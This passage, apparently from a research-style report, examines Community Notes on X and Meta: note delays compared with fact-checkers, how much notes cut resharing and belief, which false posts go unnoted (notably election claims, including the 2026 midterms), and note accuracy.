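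A few very long waits can greatly raise an average, and many notes take that long to appear. Contributors can write a note on an old post, for example when last year's hoax recirculates, and the wait then runs from the original posting date. Suppose 95 of 100 notes appear 15 hours after the post, and the other five appear after nine months. The median is 15 hours, but the average is 14 days. DDIA's figure for 2025 and ISD's median can therefore both be right.

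That explanation works only if DDIA counted from when the post was published. Chopra doesn't say in the article whether it did, but it probably did. X locks a note's status after two weeks, so if DDIA had counted from when the note was written, the average could hardly reach 14 days unless nearly every note appeared just before the two weeks ended.

DDIA's average wait fell by more than 85% between 2022 and 2025, while the medians from 2023 to early 2025 show no improvement. The average may have fallen because contributors were writing a smaller share of their notes on very old posts. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the wait may even have grown, because their median is 1.3 hours higher than the one from 2023. However, the samples differ, and the gap is too small to show a slowdown.

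If the two averages in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* cover the same notes, subtracting the 21.7 hours of rating from the 65.7-hour total leaves 44 hours. So about two-thirds of the average wait passes before anyone has written the note that X eventually shows.

The 46-hour figure comes from ISD's look at 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, collected after the storms in autumn 2024. Of these posts, 10% displayed a note. The article gives 46 hours as an average in one place and a median in another. With about five notes, one more could change either number a lot, so the figure is better evidence that notes can be very late in a crisis than of how late they usually are.

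X's 18-minute figure is a best case. X said it had rebuilt its scoring system so that a note could go live 14 minutes 33 seconds after someone wrote it, and 18 minutes 20 seconds after the post. If both times belong to the same note, the writer took less than four minutes. Engadget noted that it was unclear how often notes would appear this quickly. Under X's 2025 rules they couldn't, because the stabilisation period alone is longer than that.

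All of these figures leave out notes that never appear. Most posts with a proposed note never display one, so counting those posts as still waiting would make the median wait infinite.

### Direct comparisons with fact-checkers

A fair comparison would use claims that both note writers and fact-checkers checked, and measure the time from the same post until readers could see each correction. None of the existing comparisons does all of this, and their data are from 2022 or earlier.

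In *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2023), notes appeared an average of 10.8 days after the tweet, compared with 4.9 days for "snopes", which are replies where ordinary users link to an article from a fact-checking site. The study compared 25,912 notes from the pilot, between January 2021 and October 2022, with 52,505 snopes that linked to Snopes, PolitiFact or Truth or Fiction.

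This doesn't show how fast Snopes or any other fact-checker works. A user can link to an article only once it exists, and finding one is much quicker than researching a new claim. The two groups also picked different tweets, and only 0.9% of the tweets in the study had both a note and a snope. About 86% of notes were on tweets that started a conversation, compared with 44% of snopes. Both groups took longer to respond to these tweets than to replies, probably because people stop seeing old replies and so don't correct them. Some of the gap therefore comes from the choice of tweets.

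The comparison also makes notes look faster than they were. Pilarski and colleagues timed each note from when a contributor wrote it, which leaves out the time spent waiting for ratings, whereas a snope is public as soon as the user posts it. A later paper, *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), used a language model to identify 336,760 fact-checking replies, about 15% of all the replies in its data, and found that they tend to come before notes. Replies don't need anyone's approval, but they are easier to miss.

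*Unraveling the Potential of Crowds* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) found that the crowd was faster than fact-checkers, but it studied Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking site in Taiwan. Anyone can submit a suspicious message to Cofacts or answer one. Users vote answers up or down, but there is no bridging algorithm, and people can read an answer before it passes any threshold, so Cofacts has no equivalent of X's rating delay.

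Zhao and Naaman matched requests on Cofacts with articles from two professional Taiwanese sites, MyGoPen and Taiwan FactCheck Center, and measured response times from the first request. In 879 matched cases, neither site had published an article by the time of that request. Cofacts volunteers answered first in most of these cases. According to the paper's text, they did so in 754, but its table lists 618 wins for Cofacts, 65 for the professionals and 196 same-day ties.

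Measuring time from the request favours the volunteers, who see it at once, while a professional may not hear of the rumour until later. Cofacts also depended heavily on a few people, and one account wrote about 48% of all its answers. But when Zhao and Naaman left out the nine most active accounts, the volunteers still came first more than 80% of the time.

The closest thing to a race between notes and fact-checks on Twitter is Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*. They used Birdwatch notes up to September 2021 and found 2,208 tweets whose claims seemed to match a professional fact-check:

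| Order of events | Tweets |
|---|---|
| Fact-check, then tweet, then note | About 2,036 |
| Tweet, then note, then fact-check | 129 |
| Tweet, then fact-check, then note | 26 |
| Note and fact-check on the same day | 17 |

In most of the 2,208 cases, fact-checkers had dealt with the claim before the tweet was posted. Of the 172 tweets that came before any fact-check, the note was first for 129, or 75%. In those cases, notes appeared about ten times as fast as fact-checks on average. Augenstein and colleagues cite this study as showing that the crowd was quicker than experts in less than 6% of cases. That percentage is correct (129 is 5.8% of 2,208), but it counts the experts as quicker on every claim they had checked before the tweet was posted.

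Many of the matches between tweets and fact-checks may be loose. The researchers checked the 500 tweets that most resembled a fact-check and found a genuine match for only 75 (15%). Paid online workers then matched 2,208 of 5,322 tweets (41%), although most of these tweets resembled the fact-checks less closely. The study also timed when contributors wrote their notes, before Twitter showed notes on its main service.

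Recent claims about speed rely largely on this older work. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* and concluded that volunteers can annotate misleading posts much faster than professionals, citing Saeed and colleagues, Zhao and Naaman, and a 2021 experiment with crowd ratings. They also warn that annotating a post quickly does not necessarily correct it, because many notes never become public. A search of recent preprints found no direct speed comparison from 2025 or 2026.

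Volunteers' notes could often still appear before fact-checks, because X's rating stage typically takes six or seven hours, which would not cancel a lead of several days in writing. But this applies only to the minority of notes that pass. If X never shows a note, a fact-check published a week after the note was written still appears first.

### When a note relies on a fact-check

Some note writers use fact-checkers' work, so notes and fact-checks are not fully independent. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) examined the links in 664,000 English notes on posts that the note writers considered misleading. At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among shown notes and 1% among rejected ones.

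An earlier study found that only 1.2% of links went to fact-checkers. Borenstein and colleagues think it used a shorter list of fact-checking organisations and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as ordinary news. Even their figure is a minimum, because a note writer can learn from a fact-check and then link to the study or document it relied on.

A note that relies on a fact-check can only be written after it. If a contributor corrects the vaccine video by linking to AFP's article, AFP has already found the evidence and asked the experts. The time between the post and the writing of the note includes any of that work only if the post appeared before AFP had finished.

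Existing professional articles seem to save Cofacts volunteers time. Volunteers took a median of 17 minutes to answer a request about a claim that a professional site had already covered, and about 12 hours longer if no professional ever covered it. Of 897 matched requests that came after a professional article, 454 got an answer that linked directly to one of the two professional sites. Zhao and Naaman caution that professionals may avoid the trickiest questions, so the articles may not account for the whole difference.

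Most notes don't depend directly on fact-checkers. About 93% of shown notes in Borenstein and colleagues' data didn't link to one, so they could have appeared before any fact-check. Links to fact-checks are more common among shown notes, but that doesn't prove that a fact-check helps a note to pass. Writers may find fact-checks most easily for clear-cut falsehoods, which raters would have agreed on anyway.

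Which is faster also depends on whether the goal is to correct a claim or a particular post. Fact-checkers had already debunked most of the claims in Saeed and colleagues' sample, but the new tweets repeating them carried no correction, and fact-checkers have little reason to publish the same article twice. Where Meta still works with fact-checkers, it can extend an existing label to matching copies of a post, which may be quicker than waiting for a volunteer to write a note. On X, an old fact-check usually reaches a new post only if a user adds it.

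### Which claims each side reaches first

Volunteers tend to respond before fact-checkers when a public source settles the matter. One tweet in Borenstein and colleagues' data used an electoral map to argue that fraud had hidden a Republican majority in California. A contributor recognised that the map showed Ronald Reagan's 1984 victory and linked to Wikipedia. Old or mislabelled pictures often need little further investigation once someone finds the original. In Saeed and colleagues' data, a tweet put President Biden's approval rating at 11%, and a contributor linked to a polling tracker seven days before a fact-checker published.

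Volunteers also have an advantage in speed when a new post repeats an old claim, because the research already exists. Many of these claims are about health or elections. Fact-checkers have usually investigated them already, but volunteers may respond to the new post sooner.

Professionals do better when someone has to obtain new information. On Cofacts, they were first in about 4% of cases where at least one side answered within a day, and in 22% of cases where both sides took longer. In one case about a new medical technology, a volunteer confirmed that the technology was on the market, while MyGoPen confirmed with a hospital that it didn't have the technology.

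Fact-checkers are also more likely to have already covered a claim when it is a conspiracy theory or otherwise belongs to a larger story. Borenstein and colleagues found that notes on such posts were about twice as likely to cite a fact-check. Notes are limited to 280 characters, so a writer can link to a long investigation but can't reproduce it. Notes on health, science and scams also cited fact-checks more often than notes on technology or sport.

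For political claims, whether notes or fact-checks come first depends on whether the delay is measured to when a note is written or to when readers see it. In Pilarski and colleagues' data, contributors wrote notes on political tweets about 23% faster than on comparable tweets about other subjects, and took about 17% longer on science tweets. But political notes have particular trouble winning the approval from both sides that they need to be shown. A contributor may write the first correction of a politician's false claim within hours, but readers may still see a fact-checker's verdict before the note.

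## How much a shown note reduces sharing and belief

Once X displays a note, people repost the post about half as often as they otherwise would. Most reposting has already happened by then, so notes cut a post's total reposts by only about 12% to 16%. In experiments, notes also make people somewhat more sceptical of misleading posts. The data on sharing end in June 2024, before X allowed AI to write notes.

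### Estimating what would have happened without the note

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts with at least one proposed note between March and June 2023, recording reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. Of these posts, 6,757 displayed a note. The team used the other 33,321, which never displayed one, to estimate how the 6,757 would have spread without a note.

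For each post with a shown note, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of similar posts without one. They chose the weights so that, until the note appeared, the average matched the real post in engagement, the author's follower count and the shape of the repost chains.

Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears. At the same age, two comparison posts had 800 and 1,600 reposts, so weights of 75% and 25% give them an average of 1,000. If those posts then grow to 1,000 and 2,400 reposts, their weighted average rises to 1,350, which is the estimate for the noted post had it received no note. If the noted post actually ends at 1,190, it has gained 190 reposts after the note instead of the estimated 350. The estimated reduction is therefore 46% of the reposts made after the note appeared, but only 12% of the post's total reposts.

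These invented numbers are close to the real averages 48 hours after a note appeared:

| Measure | Estimate without a note | Actual count with a note | Change after the note | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 2,234 | 1,975 | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | 16,089 | 13,955 | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | 2,270 | 2,112 | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | 2.89 million | 2.73 million | −13.5% | −5.5% |

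Reposts fell much more than views. The two figures imply roughly 38% fewer reposts per view, so the main change was in what people did when they saw the post. Replies fell less than reposts, and the remaining replies were angrier, according to *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024).

The method passed several checks. When Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had appeared an hour early, they found no effect during that hour. Their conclusions also held when they used only comparison posts whose hidden notes had scored well. However, if a news report debunks a claim, raters may approve a note at the same time that users stop sharing the post. The note's estimated effect would then include a fall in sharing that the news report caused.

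### Why estimates range from 25% to 62%

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known higher figure, a 62% fall in later reposts. The journal version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (2026), revised it to 61.2%. The researchers matched each post that displayed a note with a similar post that didn't, and compared how reposting changed on each when the note appeared. For example, if hourly reposts fall from 100 to 20 on the post with the note and from 100 to 50 on its match, the estimated reduction is 60%, because 20 is 60% less than 50.

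Much of the gap between 46% and 62% comes from when the researchers collected their data. In Chuai and colleagues' preprint, notes cut later reposts by about 25% in the first two months after the US launch in October 2022, but by 70.5% after 21 months. For the four months that overlap with Slaughter and colleagues' study, the preprint's estimates were between 45.6% and 55.2%.

The 61.2% figure also leaves out most late notes, which have the weakest effects. Chuai and colleagues recorded each post's first 36 hours and compared reposts for up to 12 hours after the note. If a note appeared after the first day, less than 12 hours of data remained.

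*Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* reports a similar fall of 49.1%, based on a comparison of 575 posts whose notes scored just above the display threshold with 711 whose notes scored just below it. Raters had judged the two sets of notes almost equally good, so the main difference was whether the public could see them.

The lowest estimate comes from a randomised test that Twitter ran during the pilot. People who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the post than people who didn't, according to Slaughter and colleagues' summary of Wojcik and colleagues. Random assignment rules out a coincidence such as the news report, but the test measured individual decisions. Total spread can fall by more than each person's likelihood of sharing, because when someone doesn't repost, some of their followers never see the post and can't repost it either.

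Notes reduce reposting most among people with no tie to the author. Chuai and colleagues found that later reposts fell by 68.2% among users who had never interacted with the author, and by 58.6% among those who had. Slaughter and colleagues similarly found that notes shortened long chains of reposts by more than the overall fall in reposts would explain. Reposts fell almost equally among left-leaning (62.5%) and right-leaning users (62.6%). Notes had less effect on posts by influential accounts and on posts about health or politics.

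### How delay reduces the effect

A note can prevent only the reposts that haven't happened yet:

> reduction in total reposts = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note

In *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, posts reached half of their reposts after five hours and 80% after 16 hours. If a note cuts later reposts by 46%, showing it at five hours reduces total reposts by 50% × 46%, or 23%. Showing it at 16 hours reduces them by 20% × 46%, or about 9%.

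Getting a note out sooner can matter more than making it more persuasive. If 80% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, a note that cuts later reposts by 62% instead of 46% still reduces the total by only about 12%.

Slaughter and colleagues' results, divided into four equal groups by the speed of the note, follow the same pattern. Dividing the total reduction by the reduction after the note gives the share of reposts that were still to come, and so the share that had already happened:

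| Time from post to shown note | Reposts before the note | Reduction after the note | Reduction in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 72% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 89% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 98% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Late notes have fewer reposts left to prevent, and they prevent a smaller share of them. This may be because people who share a two-day-old post are more committed to it, or because the posts in the four groups differ in other ways. In the slowest group, posts gained 13.6% more new views and 27.0% more new replies than estimated without a note. A late note may therefore draw some attention back to a post that people had stopped viewing.

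Across all the posts in each study, notes reduced total reposts by an estimated 11.6% in Slaughter and colleagues' data, 14.9% in Chuai and colleagues' and 16.3% in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*. These estimates exceed the 9% in the first calculation partly because popular posts tend to get their notes sooner. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, about 75% of reposts came before the note.

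Chuai and colleagues estimated that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. They could not detect a reduction for notes appearing after 24 hours. The two-hour estimate is uncertain because only 5.2% of the notes in their data appeared within four hours. It also depends on faster notes being just as convincing.

Professional labels may face the same limit. Chuai and colleagues cite internal Meta data suggesting that labels on false election posts reduced the posts' total sharing by about 8%. Meta also claimed that labelling false posts and showing them to fewer people cut later sharing by about 80%. The posts and methods differ too much to rank professional labels against crowd notes. Meta's 80% also includes the effect of showing the posts to fewer people, which the 61.2% for notes does not.

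### Why the roll-out study found no effect

*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no measurable reduction in retweets or likes attributable to notes. Borenstein and colleagues thought it curious that the same researchers had also reported a fall of about 61%, and described the null result as the newer one. The null result was published in late 2024, but its data end in April 2023, more than a year before the data behind the 61% figure.

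The researchers compared posts from before and after Twitter made notes public, because they had only each post's final totals and couldn't measure how its sharing changed once a note appeared. After the US launch, posts with a shown note received 35.5% fewer retweets, relative to misleading posts without one. But retweets of posts that contributors had judged accurate fell by 39.5% on the same comparison, even though Twitter didn't display notes on those posts, so something other than the notes must have caused at least that second fall.

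The researchers then directly compared posts that displayed notes with the accurate posts. Posts with notes got 17% fewer retweets, but the 95% range runs from 41% fewer to 17% more. A true reduction of 12% is well within that range, and the early effect was probably smaller. If a quarter of a post's reposts are still to come when the note appears, and the note cuts those by 25%, as notes did in the first two months, total reposts fall by only about 6%.

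The 46%, the 62% and the null result can therefore all be right. Notes sharply reduced the reposts that came after them, but too few reposts came that late for the effect to stand out in the final totals. A second test, which compared posts on either side of the display threshold, is harder to reconcile with a large effect. Its point estimate was an increase in retweets, though a 6% reduction is within its margin of error.

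### Deleted posts and authors' later behaviour

Notes also lead some users to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues first estimated that a shown note raised the odds of deletion by 103.4%, then revised the increase to 94.3% in the journal version. They got both estimates by comparing posts whose notes scored just above 0.40 with posts whose notes scored just below it.

Doubling the odds of deletion does not quite double the share of posts deleted. In the preprint's data, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with a shown note and 9.8% of posts without a shown note. The odds of deletion were about 0.21 (17.3 to 82.7) with a shown note and 0.11 (9.8 to 90.2) without one. The odds are almost twice as high with a shown note, but the share deleted is 7.5 percentage points higher, and more than four in five posts with a shown note stay up.

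X doesn't reveal when an author deleted a post, so some deletions may have happened before the note appeared. Still, the sharp jump at 0.40 suggests that displaying the note caused many of the deletions. Slaughter and colleagues' estimates apply to posts that stay on the platform, so deletions may reduce sharing beyond the 11.6%.

Correcting a post doesn't seem to make its author more careful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared, and compared them with the same periods around posts whose notes X never displayed (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*). After a first correction, the number of original posts changed by −0.1% (95% range −2.7% to +2.6%). They found no clear change in misleading posts either.

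The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material before a correction, as scored by a language model, posted 10.2% more after it. The evidence that they also posted 8.3% more misleading material was weaker. A note can therefore limit the effect of one post while the account that posted it goes on to post more.

### Trust and belief

People trust notes more than bare warning labels, mainly because notes explain what is wrong. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 real posts, half of them misleading. Participants saw the misleading posts with either no correction, a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers or a real note that X's algorithm had approved.

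Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59 for expert flags, 57 for community flags and 63 for notes. Attributing a flag to the community instead of experts therefore didn't increase trust. Average trust in notes was 68 among Biden supporters and 58 among Trump supporters. People who said they seldom relied on fact-checks, the group where a gain in trust is most needed, trusted notes no more than expert flags.

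Augenstein and colleagues point out that no participant saw an explanation written by a professional fact-checker, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer volunteers' explanations to professionals'. The fair conclusion is that platforms should explain their corrections, whoever writes them.

Notes also raised people's ratings of how misleading the misleading posts were by 9.6 points compared with no correction, against 7.1 for expert flags and 6.0 for community flags. But expert flags did more to reassure people about the accurate posts. On the combined measure of how well people told misleading posts from accurate ones, notes improved performance by 6.4 points and expert flags by 6.1, a difference that could easily be chance.

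In a second experiment, Drolsbach and colleagues added an explicit "misleading" label to the notes. The label raised ratings of how misleading the false posts were by another 2.0 points. Average trust did not change, but trust rose by 2.5 points among Trump supporters and fell by 2.6 among Biden supporters. X's more neutral wording, which says that readers "added context", may therefore make notes slightly less effective.

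Borenstein and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kankham and Hou (2024) in which notes and links to related news articles both reduced belief in misleading posts. Notes were more effective than articles against positive rumours but less effective against negative ones.

In these experiments, everyone sees the correction and answers immediately. On X, people may scroll past the note or see the false claim again elsewhere. Field data show what people did, but not what they believed. Slaughter and colleagues caution that users may stop reposting a corrected post because they don't want to endorse it in public, even if they still agree with it.

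### Readers who see no note

Slaughter and colleagues' figures imply that the average post with a displayed note got about 1.7 million of its 2.73 million views before the note appeared. Their data don't show whether the early viewers later saw the note. Seeing a false claim repeatedly can make people more likely to believe it, even if they doubted it at first, so preventing later views still has some value.

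Posts that never display a note may seem more credible because other posts do. *Fact-check?* cites a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made people rate the unlabelled ones as more accurate. Slaughter and colleagues couldn't test for this on X.

Drolsbach and colleagues found that when misleading posts carried notes, participants rated accurate posts without notes as 3.2 points less misleading. Flags had a larger effect, about 5 points. In that experiment, participants were right to infer that a post without a correction was accurate, because every misleading post in those groups had one. On X, many misleading posts never display a note, so the same inference would make some false posts more believable.

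## Which false posts never receive a note

False posts about elections and posts by prominent political accounts are among the least likely to display a note on X, because raters on opposite sides rarely agree on the correction. Many other false posts get no note because nobody writes one or too few people rate it. The notes that appear are usually accurate, though the best evidence for this covers only notes about COVID-19 vaccines.

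### How many notes X and Meta show

Mohammadi and colleagues found that X showed 8.3% of the notes written up to January 2025 and left 87.7% undecided. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, whose data run to March 2025, counted only notes that call a post misleading, and found that X showed 11.97% of them and left 85.22% undecided. The other 27% of notes argue that a post needs no correction, and X never displays those. X therefore showed 11.97% of the remaining 73%, or 8.7% of all notes, so the two studies nearly agree.

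Truong and colleagues report that the share peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025. All of these figures predate AI note writers.

De la Fuente and colleagues told the Oversight Board that Meta had published about 6% of the notes written by September 2025, when an executive said that 70,000 contributors had written 15,000. That is roughly 900 published notes since the programme's launch in the spring. By October 2026 Meta was publishing about that many every four days, at an average of 240 a day, according to *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Meta doesn't reveal how many notes go unpublished, so the growth could come from contributors writing more notes, easier approval or both.

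None of these shares measures how many false posts get a correction. Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% displayed one at some point, but even this figure leaves out every false post on which nobody wrote a note.

### Posts with no notes or few ratings

After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 widely seen posts with false claims about who the shooter was. Just over 20% displayed a note. Of the rest, almost 15% had a hidden note, so contributors had written nothing on about two-thirds of the 50 posts. In the team's hurricane sample, 10% of posts displayed a note and half of the others had a hidden one, so about 45% had none. Both samples are small and consist of popular posts, and obscure false posts are probably less likely to receive a note.

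A small share of contributors write many of the notes, and they concentrate on a few targets. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 1% of the people entitled to write notes had written 31.2% of them, and 35.8% of all notes were on posts by just 1,000 accounts. Elon Musk's account had drawn over 19,000 notes on about 3,300 posts. Requests from ordinary users spread attention only a little. Of the posts on which someone requested a note, 93.5% had fewer than five requests, and even among those with five or more, only 17.1% displayed a note.

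Ratings are just as uneven. The average note in the same data had 77 ratings, but the median note had 26. X could not score 16.9% of the notes because they had fewer than five ratings.

A shortage of ratings can't be the only obstacle, though. Half of all notes had at least 26 ratings, well above the ten or so that a note needs, but only about 15% got a verdict of any kind. Even if all of those came from the well-rated half, at least a third of all notes had 26 or more ratings and no verdict. Their raters disagreed, approved too weakly, or were drawn too heavily from one side.

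A shortage of ratings has probably become more common since then, because the number of notes has grown much faster than the number of ratings. The shortage may also worsen itself, if contributors leave because their notes aren't published and fewer people remain to rate notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which having a note published made first-time contributors 5% more likely to stay. Most never have a note published, and Truong and colleagues report that the share of writers still active six months after their first note dropped from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

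### Support from only one side

A note that links to court rulings against a stolen-election claim may win approval from only one political side, in which case the bridging algorithm keeps it hidden. A better source would help only if it persuaded some of the people who had rejected the note. A note on a fake cryptocurrency giveaway doesn't have this problem, because neither party has a stake in the scam.

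Because the algorithm's viewpoint line follows the main political divide in all 13 countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined, the claims that divide a country most sharply are the ones on which a note has most trouble passing. Drawing on 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, they compared notes about four elections with all notes written in the same period, from a month before each vote to a week after it:

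| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, presidential, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, general, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, legislative, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, federal, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

In the United States, election notes passed less than half as often as notes in general, and in the three European countries they passed about a quarter less often. Notes that reported scams, fraud or impersonation passed far more often than any of these, with 39% shown.

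The comparison doesn't show how many of the hidden election notes deserved to appear. Some were surely wrong, or just argued with the person who wrote the post. De la Fuente and colleagues read the 25 notes on the 2024 US election that had drawn the most votes. They judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and up to X's standards, and X had shown two. The posts without a note included misleadingly edited footage of Trump and claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The other 14 notes fell short, so the vote was also keeping out many poor ones. These 25 were the most contested notes of the campaign, so they are a bad guide to the average political note.

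In another sample, a lack of ratings cannot explain why posts showed no note. Poynter (2024) took the 3,637 notes written on US Election Day in 2024 and kept only posts where at least one note had more than 100 ratings. According to Indicator, only 29% of the posts that made a checkable claim displayed a note. Similarly, contributors wrote some fifty notes on a false rumour about vote counts in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, and X showed none of them, as DiResta describes in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*.

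Among posts with a proposed note, the share that displayed one also varied by account. It was about 3% for Musk and below 0.1% for Kamala Harris's campaign account, but high for parody, entertainment and conspiracy-theory accounts. It was 9.7% for accounts that Twitter had verified as being of public interest before Musk's takeover, and 14.0% for unverified accounts.

These figures cover only posts still online when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected them in March 2025. By then users had deleted 33.4% of the posts that had displayed a note but only 15.1% of the others, so the true display rates are somewhat higher. In the United States, 12.9% of right-leaning users' posts with a proposed note displayed one, against 8.3% for left-leaning users, but deletions would explain part of that gap if left-leaning users delete corrected posts more often than right-leaning users do.

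Notes that pass the vote lean towards easier subjects. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted roughly 27,000 shown notes on English-language posts and found that 48% were on soft news, such as culture, entertainment and lifestyle. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 65% of the posts with a proposed note were political. The two teams used different categories and covered different languages, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with contributors writing mostly about politics and raters blocking many of those notes. Among shown notes on conspiracy theories, most dealt with the flat earth, the moon landing, weather control or 9/11. Election denial and the Great Replacement, a theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations through immigration, were less likely to get a shown note.

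Political motives are partly useful here. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which strongly political contributors flagged twice as many posts as others, with no clear loss of quality. Partisans find many of the false political posts, but partisan raters on the other side then keep many of the resulting notes from being shown.

Some political notes are shown. In the United States, 21.3% of notes that linked to a professional fact-check were shown, and the share was 26.9% for those by writers on the right-leaning side of the viewpoint line. One possible reason is that right-leaning raters accept the argument more easily from a writer whose other notes they have liked, while left-leaning raters already trust the fact-checker. It is equally possible that right-leaning writers cite fact-checks mainly on claims their own side doesn't care to defend.

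### The 2026 midterm elections

Two weeks before the US midterms of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, reported that 93.1% of the false election posts it had identified on X had no note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. One post wrongly claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk had promoted at least four false claims about the midterms, and none of those posts had a note. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) adds that posts spreading 23 of 27 viral falsehoods went unflagged.

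NewsGuard seems to have started from a list of claims that it had judged false and that had already spread widely. This is a fair way to test whether notes reach viral election falsehoods, and in October they mostly didn't, but it is a poor way to estimate how X handles false posts in general. It may even slightly understate how well notes work on election posts, because a claim that an early note had stopped would be less likely to make the list. Some posts may also have gained a note after NewsGuard looked.

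The exact calculation behind the 93.1% is unclear. NewsGuard's election tracker counted 382 appearances of the 27 claims on 12 platforms, 55% of them on X, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). That makes about 210 appearances on X, not 188, so the 93.1% may leave some out. The news reports also don't separate posts that nobody wrote a note for from posts whose notes failed the vote, and X would need a different remedy for each.

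In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group that tracks online speech, found that 209 of 283 misleading election posts, or 74%, displayed no accurate note (reported by Fortune, 2024). The difference between this figure and NewsGuard's 93.1% could come entirely from the choice of posts. The Center chose posts whose claims independent fact-checkers had called false or misleading, as The Spokesman-Review explains, while NewsGuard used its own list.

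To study Meta's platforms, Mantzarlis started from posts that AFP had debunked. Notes appeared on 3.0% of those on Instagram, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Besides the vaccine video, the Instagram posts without a note included a claim that nicotine can cure neurological disorders and an originally satirical accusation of fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time.

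AFP's choices aren't representative and may differ between the two platforms, but the 3.0% figure shows that Meta's contributors rarely corrected what AFP thought worth correcting. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, fears that notes give "the outward appearance of correcting falsehoods" while the most important claims receive none.

For the midterms, Mantzarlis started instead from notes that Meta had published. The company's public page lists only about 40 recent notes, but it draws on a data feed that seems to contain every note published in the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis saved the feed daily from 4 October to 3 November and collected 6,519 notes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. That is about 210 a day, or nearly 90% of the number Meta says it publishes. Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, classified 1,669 of the notes as about US politics.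 Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications and agreed with nine in ten of those.

About a quarter of the notes were political, with a higher share on Threads and Facebook than on Instagram. Some corrected politicians, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context. The data are a nearly complete record of the notes Meta's users could see in the month before the vote. However, they leave out false posts that had no note, so they can't be used to calculate the share of false posts that received one.

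### What professional fact-checkers cover

Samples drawn from fact-checks greatly overstate how much misinformation fact-checkers cover. AFP had by definition covered every post in Mantzarlis's Instagram sample, and at least one fact-checker had covered each claim in the Center's 2024 sample.

Volunteers and professional fact-checkers work on largely different material. Saeed and colleagues started with tweets that volunteers had given Birdwatch notes, and could confirm few matches with professional fact-checks. Fact-checkers had apparently passed over most of what volunteers found worth a note, much as Instagram's volunteers passed over most of what AFP checked.

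Professional fact-checkers didn't label more posts either. Meta says its 240 notes a day are twice what its US fact-checking programme produced. If so, the old programme labelled about 120 posts a day across platforms with hundreds of millions of American users. It isn't clear whether Meta's comparison includes matching copies of a post, to which it applied the same verdict.

The share of all false posts that professionals cover is therefore unknown, though it is almost certainly small. Measuring it would require drawing a random sample of posts, identifying the false ones without relying on either system, and then looking for both notes and fact-checks. None of the samples above was drawn that way. They support the narrower conclusion that fact-checkers can publish a verdict on a divisive claim whether or not the two sides agree, while volunteers on X usually can't get a note on such a claim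 displayed.

### Accuracy of the notes that appear

The most cited evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA by a team at the University of California San Diego. The team drew a random sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines from the first year after notes went worldwide in December 2022. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They found 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. The notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, in 49% of cases, moderately credible ones, such as major news outlets, in 44%, and weak ones, such as blogs, in 7%.

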